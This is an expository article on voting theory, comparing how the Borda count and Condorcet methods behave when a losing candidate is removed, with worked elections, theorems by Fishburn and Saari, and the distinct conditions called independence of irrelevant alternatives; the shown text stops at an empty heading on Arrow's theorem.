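# Independence of irrelevant alternatives: Borda and Condorcet winners when a candidate is removed

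## The Borda count, the Condorcet winner and the removal test

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a requirement on procedures that turn many people's preferences into a single choice. The idea is that a losing option should not affect which option wins. If a committee picks A from ten applicants, it should still pick A when one of the other nine withdraws. Theorists use the same name for several different conditions based on this idea, but a simple test shows the problem without any of them. We remove a losing candidate, keep every voter's opinion of the remaining candidates the same, and count again to see whether the winner changes.

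The Borda count and the Condorcet winner both date from eighteenth-century France, but they fare differently on the removal test. The Borda count awards points for places in each voter's ranking, and its winner can change when a candidate with no chance of winning is removed. A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others, compared one at a time, and so still beats everyone who remains when any other candidate is removed.

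A candidate here is any option that people rank, such as a person in an election, an AI system's response to a prompt, or an AI model on a leaderboard. The arithmetic is the same in each case.

### Rankings, profiles and pairwise majorities

A ranking is one voter's list of the candidates from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* formally defines a ranking as placing every candidate either above or below every other, and placing X above Z whenever it places X above Y and Y above Z. The profile is the full list of the voters' rankings. A pairwise result is the number of voters who rank each of two candidates above the other, ignoring the remaining candidates. An aggregation rule turns a profile, or the pairwise results drawn from it, into a winner or a collective ranking.

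Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) was a mathematician and naval officer. The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794) was a mathematician and the permanent secretary of the French Academy of Sciences. According to Barnett's *The French Connection* (2021), Borda's short memoir on elections came out in 1784 and Condorcet's *Essai* on probability and majority decisions in 1785. Borda dated his ideas to a 1770 talk, but Barnett says no archival evidence of it has emerged.

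Borda and Condorcet both started from the same complaint about plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite and the candidate with the most votes wins. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda imagined 21 voters, of whom 8 vote for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so A wins. But suppose the 13 voters who did not choose A all rank A last. Then either B or C would beat A by 13 to 8 in a two-candidate contest. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

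Borda's remedy was to collect full rankings and award points for each place. Last place gets a fixed number of points, and the points rise by an equal step with each higher place. Borda made the steps equal because the ballot gives no grounds for unequal ones. When a voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, nothing shows whether that voter thinks B is closer to A or to C. Borda gave 1 point for last place. The modern convention gives 0, which lowers every candidate's total by the same amount and changes no result. With three candidates, first place therefore gets 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

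Borda also proved that these points have a second meaning. A voter who puts A first among three would vote for A in both of A's two-way contests. A voter who puts A second would vote for A in one of them, and a voter who puts A last in neither. So a candidate's points equal the votes that the candidate would collect if the group held every two-way contest. The Borda score is therefore the number of times that voters rank a candidate above another candidate, summed over all voters and all other candidates. If n(X, Y) stands for the number of voters who rank X above Y, then

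Borda score of X = the sum of n(X, Y) over every other candidate Y.

A candidate's Borda score on a single ballot is the number of candidates ranked below them. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Other Voting Systems for Three or More Candidates* teaches this way of counting. In Borda's example, one of A's supporters puts B second and the other seven put C second. The scores are 16 for A, 21 for B and 26 for C, so C wins despite having the fewest first places.

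Condorcet wanted the same rankings and two-way contests as Borda. Borda added up the votes from all the contests, but Condorcet, as Barnett explains, used the votes in each contest only to decide who won it. A candidate who wins every contest is now called a Condorcet winner. In Borda's example, C is the Condorcet winner, beating both A and B by 13 votes to 8, though Barnett notes that Borda did not remark on it.

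A Condorcet winner need not exist. Condorcet described 60 voters among whom A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. This is a majority cycle, even though every voter's ranking is consistent.

### Five voters, three candidates

The smallest disagreement between the two ideas takes five voters.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
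| 2 | B | C | A |

A earns 2 points from each of three voters and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B earns 1 point from each of the first three voters and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C earns 1 point from each of those two, for a total of 2. B therefore wins the Borda count. However, three of the five voters prefer A to both B and C, so A wins both head-to-head comparisons and is the Condorcet winner.

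C is in a weaker position than either, because all five voters prefer B to C. This makes C a dominated candidate, one whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate.

Each cell of the pairwise table gives the number of voters who prefer the row's candidate to the column's candidate. The sum of a row is that candidate's Borda score.

| | above A | above B | above C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
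| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Now delete C from all five rankings. Three voters are left with A above B, and two with B above A.

| | above A | above B | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 |

A wins the Borda count by 3 to 2 and is still the Condorcet winner by the same score. The cells for A against B are the same in both tables because no voter changed their ranking of A and B, but the Borda winner changed from B to A.

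Removing C changes the winner from B to A because B loses the 5 points it collected against C, while A loses only 3. That two-point advantage had outweighed A's one-point lead over B in the direct contest. The three voters who prefer A to B rank B directly behind A, so each gives A one point more than B. The two voters who prefer B to A rank C between them, so each gives B two points more than A. B therefore gains 4 points on A from the second group and loses 3 to A from the first. Without C, each ballot separates A and B by only one point, so A wins 3 to 2.

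On Borda's reasoning, each step in a ranking represents an equal difference in merit, so the wider gap matters. B is two steps above A on those two ballots, and A is only one step above B on the other three. A critic can answer that the gap is wider only because C was ranked between B and A. The two voters may think B, C and A nearly equal, and the three may think A far better than B. The ballots cannot settle this disagreement because they record the order of the candidates but not the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the broader dispute, over whether to elect the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner, as unsettled.

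MacIver, in *Some more small elections*, a blog post, gives this same profile with numbers in place of letters. He thinks it likely, without a proof, that no smaller election separates the two winners, if one compares elections by the number of candidates first and the number of voters second. He is right, and the proof is short:

- With two candidates, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote.
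- With three candidates and one or two voters, a Condorcet winner stands first on every ballot and so has the top score.
- With three candidates and three voters, a Condorcet winner has at least 2 votes in each of two contests, hence at least 4 points. A rival has at most 1 + 3 = 4, which is enough to tie but not to win.
- With three candidates and four voters, a Condorcet winner has at least 3 + 3 = 6 points and a rival at most 1 + 4 = 5.

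*Voting Rules*, the Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), gives a three-voter example in which two voters rank b, a, c and one ranks a, c, b. Candidates a and b tie with Borda scores of 4, and a wins because ties are broken alphabetically. When c is removed, b wins by 2 to 1. With five voters, the same reversal can occur without a tie-break.

### What counts as passing or failing

The removal test runs as follows.

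1. Apply the rule to a profile and note who wins.
2. Choose a candidate who lost and delete that candidate from every ranking.
3. Change nothing else. The voters are the same people, and each keeps the remaining candidates in the same order as before.
4. Apply the same rule afresh to the shortened rankings.

A rule fails the removal test on a profile if removing a losing candidate changes the winner. To pass the test overall, the rule must keep the same winner for every profile, whichever losing candidate is removed.

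The last step needs a fresh count because the test compares the actual election with the one that would have taken place if C had never stood. If the organisers of the five-voter election only crossed out C's total and kept the old points, B would still lead by 7 to 6. The test also ignores any effect that C's absence might have on the voters, such as through a different campaign or different tactical calculations.

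The choice of which losers may be removed matters. In an 81-voter example from Condorcet's *Essai*, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. If C is removed, A beats B by 41 votes to 40. But C had some support, since 12 voters ranked C above B and 21 ranked C above A. A defender of the Borda count could argue that C was a serious option for part of the electorate and that including C gave the group information.

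That reply is harder to make for a dominated candidate. If every voter prefers B to C, nobody would choose C while B is available. Under the Borda count a dominated candidate can never win, since the candidate above it earns at least one point more on every ballot. It can still decide who does. The encyclopedia's opening example has 21 voters and four candidates, and every voter ranks B above D. The scores with and without D are these:

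| | Score with D | Points earned against D | Score without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 44 | 21 | 23 |
| C | 38 | 14 | 24 |
| D | 20 | – | – |

B wins the Borda count by six points when D is included, but C wins by one point when D is removed. C is also the Condorcet winner, beating B by 11 votes to 10. As in the five-voter case, removing a candidate whom every voter ranked below B changes the winner.

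Some rules, such as plurality voting, fail the general test but pass a milder one that removes only dominated candidates. No voter ranks a dominated candidate first, so removing one doesn't change the first-place counts or the plurality winner. Removing a loser who is not dominated can change the winner. In Borda's election with 21 voters, A wins with 8 first places, but if B withdraws, C beats A by 13 to 8. The Borda count fails both tests. It fixed the defect Borda had noticed in his example, but unlike plurality, it can produce a different winner when a dominated candidate is removed.

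A losing candidate whose removal would change the winner is commonly called a spoiler. Most people know spoilers from plurality elections, where a minor candidate draws votes from a similar major one. Macmillan uses the example of Florida in the 2000 US presidential election, where George W. Bush finished a few hundred votes ahead of Al Gore. Ralph Nader had far more supporters than that margin, and most of them would probably have turned to Gore, though the ballots recorded no second choices. A Borda spoiler can instead help the candidate ranked just above it. In the five-voter election, C takes no first places from anyone but helps B by being ranked just below B on every ballot.

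### Kinds of evidence

An election with five voters is enough to prove that the Borda count fails the removal test, even in its milder form, but it doesn't show how often the count fails. People who construct such elections choose the numbers to produce a failure, so these examples show only what is possible. A theorem can cover every profile, or every rule of some general type, and so establish what no choice of rule can avoid. But such a theorem doesn't distinguish between a rule that fails once in a million elections and one that fails often.

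To estimate how often removing a candidate changes the winner, researchers can generate random profiles from a probability model or take ballots from real elections, then delete a candidate and recount. The estimate depends on the preferences the model assigns to voters or, for real ballots, on which elections collected and published full rankings.

Developers of AI systems often ask people to compare responses two at a time. They then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, which training tries to raise. Under certain conditions, the fitted scores order the responses as the Borda count would, and the five-voter example also applies. Real comparison data are noisy and uneven, however, so developers need an experiment to find out whether the winner changes. They can change which responses or AI models are compared, fit the scores again, and check the order of those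 that remain.

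## Constructed elections: what removing a candidate can and cannot change

In the five-voter election, removing C turned B's one-point Borda win into a one-point win for A. The same reversal occurs in larger elections for the same reason. A short formula gives the size of the reversal and shows which removals change nothing.

### How a third candidate changes the gap between two others

In the contest between two candidates a and b, a gets n(a, b) points and b gets n(b, a). The rest of the gap between their Borda scores comes from their contests with other candidates. Against a third candidate c, a gets n(a, c) points and b gets n(b, c), so c adds n(a, c) − n(b, c) to a's lead over b.

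Most ballots contribute nothing to that difference. A voter who ranks both a and b above c gives each of them a point against c, and a voter who ranks both below c gives neither a point. Only the voters who place c between a and b matter. Those who rank a above c above b give a point to a alone, and those who rank b above c above a give one to b alone. Therefore

effect of c = (number of voters who rank a above c above b) − (number who rank b above c above a),

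and

Borda score of a − Borda score of b = n(a, b) − n(b, a) + the sum of these effects over every other candidate.

Deleting candidate c removes only c's term from the difference between two other candidates' Borda scores. In the five-voter election, A leads B by one vote head to head, which contributes +1. No voter ranks A above C above B, but two rank B above C above A, so C contributes −2. The total is −1, which matches A's score of 6 and B's score of 7.

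A candidate that every voter ranks last never stands between two others on a ballot, so removing it cannot change their order. If every voter ranks b above c, then c can still change the order of a and b, but only in b's favor, because no ballot can rank them a, c, b.

Candidate c can take at most n(b, a) points off a's lead over b, because every voter who ranks b above c above a also ranks b above a. With m candidates, there are m − 2 third candidates. Even if each takes off the maximum, a stays ahead of b as long as n(a, b) is more than m − 1 times n(b, a). This requires a majority of more than two-thirds for a over b with three candidates, and more than nine-tenths with ten, so a reversal is possible against larger majorities when there are more candidates. In the five-voter election, A's majority over B was only three-fifths, which was too small to rule out a reversal.

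### Why a Condorcet winner survives

A Condorcet winner w remains the Condorcet winner when any number of the other candidates are removed. For each remaining candidate y, n(w, y) depends only on how each voter orders w and y, and removing other candidates does not change that order. A majority therefore still prefers w to every remaining candidate.

A Condorcet method elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Brams and Fishburn (2002), in the handbook chapter *Voting Procedures*, list twelve such methods, which can differ only on profiles without a Condorcet winner. On any profile with a Condorcet winner w, all twelve pass the removal test, whichever losers drop out. This guarantee doesn't cover added candidates, because w is no longer the Condorcet winner if a majority prefers a newcomer to w.

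The survival result has a partial converse. The Borda count, plurality voting and every Condorcet method follow the majority when only two candidates remain. Suppose that w wins under such a rule and still wins whichever other candidates drop out. Then w wins when only w and a rival y remain, so no majority prefers y to w. This holds for every rival, so w wins or ties all its head-to-head contests. If the number of voters is odd, ties are impossible and w must be the Condorcet winner.

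If the Borda winner loses head to head to some rival, deleting the other candidates one at a time must eventually change the winner, because the rival wins once only the two of them are left. This may take more than one deletion.

### When the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner

The converse holds only in part, because a Condorcet winner who wins the Borda count may lose it when another candidate is removed. Adding a fourth candidate, D, to the five-voter election gives an example.

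| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |

The Borda scores are 11 for A, 9 for B, 6 for D and 4 for C, so A is the Borda winner. A is also the Condorcet winner, because three of the five ballots rank A first. Removing D leaves the original five-voter election, which B wins under Borda. Removing C too makes A the Borda winner again.

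A's two-point lead over B on the full list is the sum of three terms: +1 from their own contest, +3 from D, whom three voters place between A and B, and −2 from C. Without D, B would lead A by one point. Every voter ranks D below A and C below B, so both are dominated candidates, yet an organiser who controlled the list could decide the election by choosing which of them to include. Checking that the Borda count elected the Condorcet winner is therefore not enough, because the same voters might have produced a different result with a different list of losing candidates.

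Would a different scale of points avoid the problem? Brams and Fishburn give a seven-voter profile, based on an example of Condorcet's, that rules this out for most scales. With the candidates renamed, it is:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 1 | C | A | B |

A beats both B and C by 4 votes to 3. A and B have three first places each, but B has three second places and one third, while A has two second places and two thirds. B therefore leads A by the difference between the points for second and third place. Whenever second place is worth more than third, B wins with all three candidates and A wins once C is removed. The only other possibility with three candidates is plurality voting, which gives second and third place the same points, and plurality fails the removal test in Borda's 21-voter election.

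In a larger example, the three weakest candidates decide the result. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) describes an election with 100 voters and six candidates. The first column of numbers gives the Borda scores, and each cell after it gives the number of voters who prefer the row's candidate to the column's.

| | Borda score | above a | above b | above c | above d | above e | above f |
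|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 285 | – | 51 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| b | 283 | 49 | – | 68 | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| c | 289 | 46 | 32 | – | 70 | 66 | 75 |
| d | 221 | 42 | 44 | 30 | – | 41 | 64 |
| e | 215 | 40 | 48 | 34 | 59 | – | 34 |
| f | 207 | 38 | 42 | 25 | 36 | 66 | – |

With all six candidates running, c wins the Borda count, followed by a and b. Each of these three beats each of d, e and f head to head. Removing d, e and f reverses the order of the top three, with b scoring 117, a 105 and c 78. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner both before and after the removal, but wins neither Borda count.

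Candidate c loses its lead because it collects 211 of its 289 points from the three weakest candidates, against 180 for a and 166 for b, and loses to both a and b head to head. Deleting f alone produces the order b, a, c, with scores of 225, 223 and 214. Neither b nor c is a natural choice for someone who wants the removal of minor candidates to make no difference, since each one's victory depends on which minor candidates are running.

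### How freely the rankings can vary

These elections leave open whether there are worse cases. Fishburn (1974), in *On the sum-of-ranks winner when losers are removed*, proved that there are. Adding up each candidate's places and electing the lowest total is the Borda count in another form. In the statement that Brams and Fishburn give, the theorem is as follows:

- For any number of candidates from three upwards, there is a profile with a single Borda winner x who loses the Borda count in every smaller set of candidates that contains x, apart from one set of two.

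The five-voter election has three candidates. B wins when all three run, but in one-on-one contests B beats C and loses to A. The following table shows a constructed election with four candidates and 38 voters that has the property Fishburn described.

| | above A | above B | above C | above D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 22 | 58 |
| B | 20 | – | 24 | 13 | 57 |
| C | 20 | 14 | – | 22 | 56 |
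| D | 16 | 25 | 16 | – | 57 |

A wins by one point. Deleting any one of the other three makes A lose, and each deletion produces a different winner:

| Deleted candidate | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | – | 42 | 32 | C |
| C | 40 | 33 | – | 41 | D |
| D | 36 | 44 | 34 | – | B |

In two-candidate contests, A loses to B and to C and beats only D.

Ballots that produce this table are easy to construct. If one voter ranks the candidates D, B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, D, B, both place D above B, and their votes cancel out on every other pair of candidates. Six such pairs of voters give D its 12-vote lead over B and leave every other contest tied. Building the remaining leads in the same way takes 38 voters in all.

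Such an election is possible, but its profile is artificial. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974), a companion article, describes the removal of losers as one of several sources of paradox and reports computer simulations suggesting that the most extreme forms are very unlikely in practice.

A single removal can also reverse the whole order of the remaining candidates. Brams and Fishburn show this with seven voters:

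| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | B | A | D |
| 2 | B | A | D | C |
| 2 | A | D | C | B |

The scores are 13 for A, 12 for B, 11 for C and 6 for D. Every voter ranks D immediately below A, so A gets seven points from being ranked above D, more than B or C does. Removing D reverses the order of the other three, with 8 points for C, 7 for B and 6 for A. According to Brams and Fishburn, Fishburn extended this result in 1981 to every rule that gives strictly fewer points for each lower place, with three or more candidates. Such a rule can produce any chosen order of all the candidates and the reverse order among those who remain after one is removed. Saari showed in 1982 that, for any initial order and any choice of candidate to remove, the remaining candidates can end up in any order.

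That result concerns two elections, one before and one after a removal. Saari (1990), in *The Borda dictionary*, asks what can happen across every set of two or more candidates at once. Three candidates form four such sets (the three pairs and the full set), and six candidates form 57. Under a given rule, a profile produces a list of collective rankings, one for each set. Saari's "dictionary" of the rule is the collection of all lists that profiles can produce.

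Saari compares positional rules, which award points by place, not necessarily in equal steps. For almost all of them, the dictionary contains every possible list, meaning that for any choice of one ranking for each set of candidates, some profile produces all those rankings together. This is true of plurality voting. For example, the full election and almost every smaller one could produce the same order, while the withdrawal of one particular candidate reverses the order of everyone else.

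The Borda count is more restricted. With three candidates, it is the only positional rule that cannot produce every list of rankings. With more than three, every other positional rule can produce all the lists the Borda count can, and some it cannot. Saari also shows that for any inconsistent list the Borda count can produce, a single profile produces that list under every positional rule.

Plurality voting can produce the same change of winner as the Borda count, but the removed candidate won't be a dominated one. Plurality therefore passes the removal test for dominated candidates, which the Borda count fails. Saari's lists don't show this difference because they contain only collective rankings. A list records that a majority prefers B to C, but not whether every voter does.

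The Borda count is restricted because it depends on pairwise results. A candidate's net score is the number of votes it wins in all its pairwise contests minus the number it loses, and net scores rank the candidates in the same order as Borda scores. Deleting d lowers each remaining candidate's net score by that candidate's lead over d, and Saari proves that no other positional rule has this kind of relationship. With six candidates, the 15 pairwise leads therefore determine the Borda scores in all 57 sets, while the plurality tallies for those sets can vary in 129 independent ways. Saari calculates that plurality's dictionary for six candidates is at least 10^54 times as large as Borda's.

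That number counts how many different lists are possible, so a list that arises in one profile out of ten counts the same as one that arises in one out of a billion. It is also no reason to prefer the Borda count to Condorcet methods, which are not positional rules and so fall outside the comparison. The result does show that, among rules that award points by place, none is more consistent across sets of candidates than the Borda count.

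### What a removal cannot do to the Borda order

The net-score relationship limits who can benefit from a removal. Saari imagines an election that Ann wins with Rose and Kay also running. Rose would beat Ann head to head, and Kay would beat Rose. If Rose withdraws, Ann's net score rises because her loss to Rose no longer counts, while Kay's falls. Kay therefore cannot overtake Ann. More generally, a removal lets one candidate pass another only if the first did worse than the second against the removed candidate. This is how A passes B in the five-voter election.

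The Borda count also never ranks a Condorcet winner last, a result that Saari credits to Smith. Suppose there are n voters and m candidates. The n voters each cast one vote in every two-way contest, and there are m(m − 1)/2 contests, so the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its score is above average. At least one other candidate must therefore score below average, and so below the Condorcet winner.

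The same comparison shows that a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest scores below the average and so cannot win the Borda count. This is why Fishburn's theorem has an exception. The Borda winner in that theorem loses almost every election formed by removing candidates, but must beat at least one rival head to head.

Brams and Fishburn note that the guarantee fails for every other positional rule. In Borda's own 21-voter example, plurality voting put the Condorcet winner last. The guarantee is also a weak one, because Saari shows that a Condorcet winner can come second to last with any number of candidates. Seven voters are enough to show this for four candidates:

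| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | C | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 1 | C | B | D | A |

A is the first choice of four of the seven voters but comes third under the Borda count, which gives 14 to B, 13 to C, 12 to A and 3 to D. Every voter ranks D below both B and C, yet removing D puts A first, with 8 to B's 7 and C's 6. Saari proves that the Borda count must rank a Condorcet winner above a candidate who loses every two-way contest, but nothing else about the order is fixed.

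### Majority cycles and the limits of Condorcet methods

The survival proof applies only when a Condorcet winner exists. When there is a majority cycle, Condorcet methods also fail the removal test.

Suppose that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that a rule elects A. If B is removed, any rule that follows the majority between two candidates now elects C, because a majority prefers C to A. If the rule had elected B, removing C would have made A the winner, and if it had elected C, removing A would have made B the winner. Whichever single winner the rule picks, there is a loser whose removal changes the result. Every Condorcet method follows the majority between two candidates, so every Condorcet method that always names one winner fails the removal test on every three-candidate cycle. The Borda count and plurality voting fail there for the same reason.

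The choice of method may help very little. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, with majorities of 33 for A over B, 42 for B over C and 35 for C over A, three of the rules that Brams and Fishburn describe agree on the winner:

- The Borda count gives 58 points to A, 69 to B and 53 to C.
- The rule that Brams and Fishburn call Condorcet's procedure looks at each candidate's worst result and elects whoever has the most votes there. The worst results are 25 for A, 27 for B and 18 for C.
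- Kemeny's procedure looks for the ranking of all the candidates that agrees with the voters on the largest number of pairwise preferences. The best ranking is B, C, A, with 104 agreements.

All three rules elect B, but under all three A beats B by 33 to 27 when C drops out. Copeland's procedure, which compares the number of contests each candidate wins and loses, produces a three-way tie. A tie leaves no loser to remove, so the argument doesn't apply until someone breaks the tie. A committee that has to appoint one person must break it, and the winner is then open to the same objection.

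With more than three candidates, an overall winner who loses head-to-head to some rival can be displaced by removing everyone else, though this may take several removals. This gives Condorcet methods an advantage. If the number of voters is odd and a rule follows the majority between two candidates, then by the partial converse its winner can survive every removal only if that winner is the Condorcet winner. Under Condorcet methods, the winner survives every removal on every profile that has a Condorcet winner. No other rule that follows the majority between two candidates can add to these profiles, and the Borda winner survives every removal on fewer of them, as the four-candidate example showed.

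*Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) surveys 17 procedures and calls the removal test the subset choice condition. Every procedure except range voting and majority judgment fails it, including all eight Condorcet methods. In both exceptions, voters grade the candidates. Range voting elects the candidate with the highest average grade, and majority judgment elects the one with the highest median. If voters keep their grades when a losing candidate withdraws, the other candidates' averages and medians don't change, so the winner stays the same.

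The cycle argument does not apply to electing the candidate with the highest average or median grade, because neither procedure always follows the majority between two candidates. Suppose three voters grade A and B out of ten. The first gives A 6 and B 5, the second gives A 1 and B 0, and the third gives A 0 and B 10. Two of the three prefer A, but B has both the higher average, 5 against about 2.3, and the higher median, 5 against 1. Someone who thinks a majority should decide between two candidates will not accept this way of passing the independence test. The procedures also pass only if voters don't change their grades according to who else is standing.

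Removing a candidate can create a Condorcet winner, but it cannot stop a remaining candidate from being one. In the 38-voter table, B beats A by 20 to 18 and C by 24 to 14, but loses to D by 13 to 25. No candidate wins all three contests, so there is no Condorcet winner. If D is removed, B becomes one. Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, therefore elects A from the full list and B once D is removed. If C is removed instead, B beats A, A beats D and D beats B, so there is still no Condorcet winner.

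## Three different conditions called independence, and Arrow's theorem

The removal test changes the list of candidates but not the voters' opinions, whereas the best-known condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the candidates fixed and changes some of the voters' opinions. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this condition in 1950, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, as part of a theorem about what no rule can achieve. The theorem has consequences for the removal test, but drawing them takes some care because two other conditions share the name, and Arrow's own example seems to illustrate a different condition from the one he stated.

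### What each condition requires

Arrow's independence applies to rules that turn every profile into a collective ranking, possibly with ties:

- If every voter ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is the same in both.

The Borda count violates this condition in the five-voter election. Three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. Suppose the two voters change their ballots to B, A, C, with all three candidates still running. No voter has changed their preference between A and B, but A now beats B by 8 points to 7.

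Contraction consistency keeps preferences fixed and compares the choices from different sets of candidates:

- If x is a winner from a set S, then x is also a winner from any smaller set that contains x.

John Nash used this condition in his 1950 theory of bargaining, and economists still call his version independence of irrelevant alternatives. Herman Chernoff stated it for statistical decisions in 1954, and Amartya Sen later named it property alpha. *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (Blin 1976) adapts an example from Luce and Raiffa that violates it. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses steak over spaghetti, but chooses spaghetti on learning that the kitchen also serves lobster. The choice is sensible because a kitchen that serves lobster can probably be trusted to cook spaghetti well. The removal test excludes cases like this by assuming that voters learn nothing new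 about the other candidates from a withdrawal.

If a rule always produces exactly one winner, passing the removal test on every profile is equivalent to contraction consistency, because removing losers one at a time can produce any smaller set that contains the winner.

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the remaining condition in 1959 for a chooser whose choices are partly random:

- The probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing y is the same for every set of options that contains both.

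Suppose a traveller takes the train with probability 0.52 and otherwise takes one of two buses that differ only in colour, each with probability 0.24. If one bus stops running, the traveller will presumably switch to the other, so the probabilities become 0.52 for the train and 0.48 for the remaining bus. The ratio of the train's probability to that bus's falls from more than 2 to just over 1. Luce's independence would keep the ratio constant, which would raise the train's probability to about 0.68.

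### Why none of them can replace another

Paramesh Ray examined these differences in *Econometrica* in 1973. According to Blin, Ray clarified how Arrow's condition relates to similarly named ones in economics and psychology, including Luce's. A few small examples can show that the conditions are distinct.

If we cross out C's total in the five-voter election and keep the old points, B still wins. This method always satisfies contraction consistency, since the candidate with the highest total in a set also has the highest total in any smaller set that includes them. It violates Arrow's independence, because A would have won if the two voters had put C last.

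Recounting without C makes A the winner instead of B. Under this method, the choice from any set depends only on how the voters rank its members. Arrow originally worded his condition as this requirement on choices. But the method violates contraction consistency, since B wins when all three are candidates but loses to A alone. Arrow also assumed that the choices from every set follow from a single collective ranking, and no ranking can put B first among the three while putting A above B.

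Luce's independence differs from the other two conditions. Suppose a group draws one ballot at random and elects the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still running. Each candidate's chance depends only on how the voters rank the candidates who are running, so the method satisfies a version of Arrow's independence for probabilities. In Borda's 21-voter election, A's chance is 8/21 and B's is 7/21. If C withdraws, the six ballots that rank C first count for B, and B's chance rises to 13/21. The ratio of A's chance to B's falls from 8/7 to 8/13, so the method violates Luce's independence.

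Conversely, the ratios between candidates' probabilities of winning can stay the same when someone withdraws but change when voters move C on their ballots. This happens if a group elects each candidate with a probability proportional to their original Borda total. In their work on group decisions with random choices, Pattanaik and Barrett assume Luce's axiom and a probabilistic form of Arrow's independence separately.

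The train example satisfies contraction consistency but violates Luce's independence. The train is the most likely choice whether one bus or both are running, but removing one bus changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the train and the other bus.

### Arrow's deleted candidate

Arrow illustrated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after polling. He argued that officials should blot out the dead candidate's name on every ballot and apply the procedure to the remaining names. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He then gave an election in which the Borda count doesn't give the same answer after the deletion:

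| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 1 | z | w | x | y |

If the four places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8, y with 7 and w with 5. If y drops out and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1, x and z tie at 7. x's two-point lead over z came from the two ballots that ranked y between them. As Arrow pointed out, y is a dominated candidate because every voter prefers x to y.

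Contraction consistency holds when y is removed, because x is still one of the winners. It fails when w is removed too, because z, which had tied with x for first place, then loses to x by 2 votes to 1. Arrow's choice axiom is stricter and already fails when y is removed. It requires that if any of the old winners remain, they are the only winners from the smaller set. Lahiri (1995), in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, notes that the axiom is equivalent to Nash's condition when every choice is a single option.

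Arrow's formal condition differs from both versions. It compares two profiles over the same candidates, whereas in the story a candidate disappears and nobody's preferences change. Arrow says in the article that the condition assumes a fixed set of alternatives, but he told the story again in his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

Blin calls the example unrelated to the condition and suggests "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) also says that the example apparently does not illustrate the condition. It cites Hansson, who argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, and Bordes and Tideman, who took the opposite view in 1991.

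The example can be repaired by keeping y in the election and having the first two voters move it to last place, so that their ballots read x, z, w, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z now tie at 10. No voter has changed the order of x and z, so the Borda count violates Arrow's formal condition as well.

### From deleting a name to changing the ballots

The same repair works for many other rules. Suppose a rule always names one winner and, when candidates withdraw, the organisers apply it again to the shortened ballots. Suppose also that removing a candidate whom every voter ranks last never changes the winner. The Borda count and plurality voting meet this last assumption if the organisers use a fixed order to break ties.

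Suppose removing a losing candidate c changes the winner from x to y. Instead of removing c, move c to the bottom of every ballot. Removing c from these new ballots leaves the same shortened ballots as before, so y wins. Since c is last on every new ballot, y must also win with c still on them, provided c does not win. Moving c has therefore changed the winner from x to y, although no voter has changed the order of x and y. This violates Arrow's independence, because the collective ranking has x above y in the original profile and y above x in the new one.

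In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) uses this link to discuss spoilers in Arrow's framework, where the set of candidates is fixed. He treats a candidate who does not run as if every voter ranked that candidate last.

Without such an assumption, a rule can satisfy Arrow's independence and still have a removal failure. For example, a rule could copy the first voter's ranking when three candidates run and the second voter's when two run. It satisfies Arrow's independence for each number of candidates because it copies a single ballot. But removing a candidate can change the winner, because a different voter then decides.

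The opposite inference holds without the assumption about last place. Suppose x wins in one profile and y in another, although every voter ranks x and y in the same order in both. Once every other candidate is deleted, the two profiles have identical ballots, so the same candidate must win both. The other candidate won one of the original elections and now loses it, so the rule fails the removal test at one of the deletions.

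Arrow's independence also covers candidates who are not in contention to win. If moving c changes only the order of the third and fourth candidates, the rule violates Arrow's independence, but the winner is the same in both profiles. The link is therefore exact only for violations that change the winner.

### The theorem

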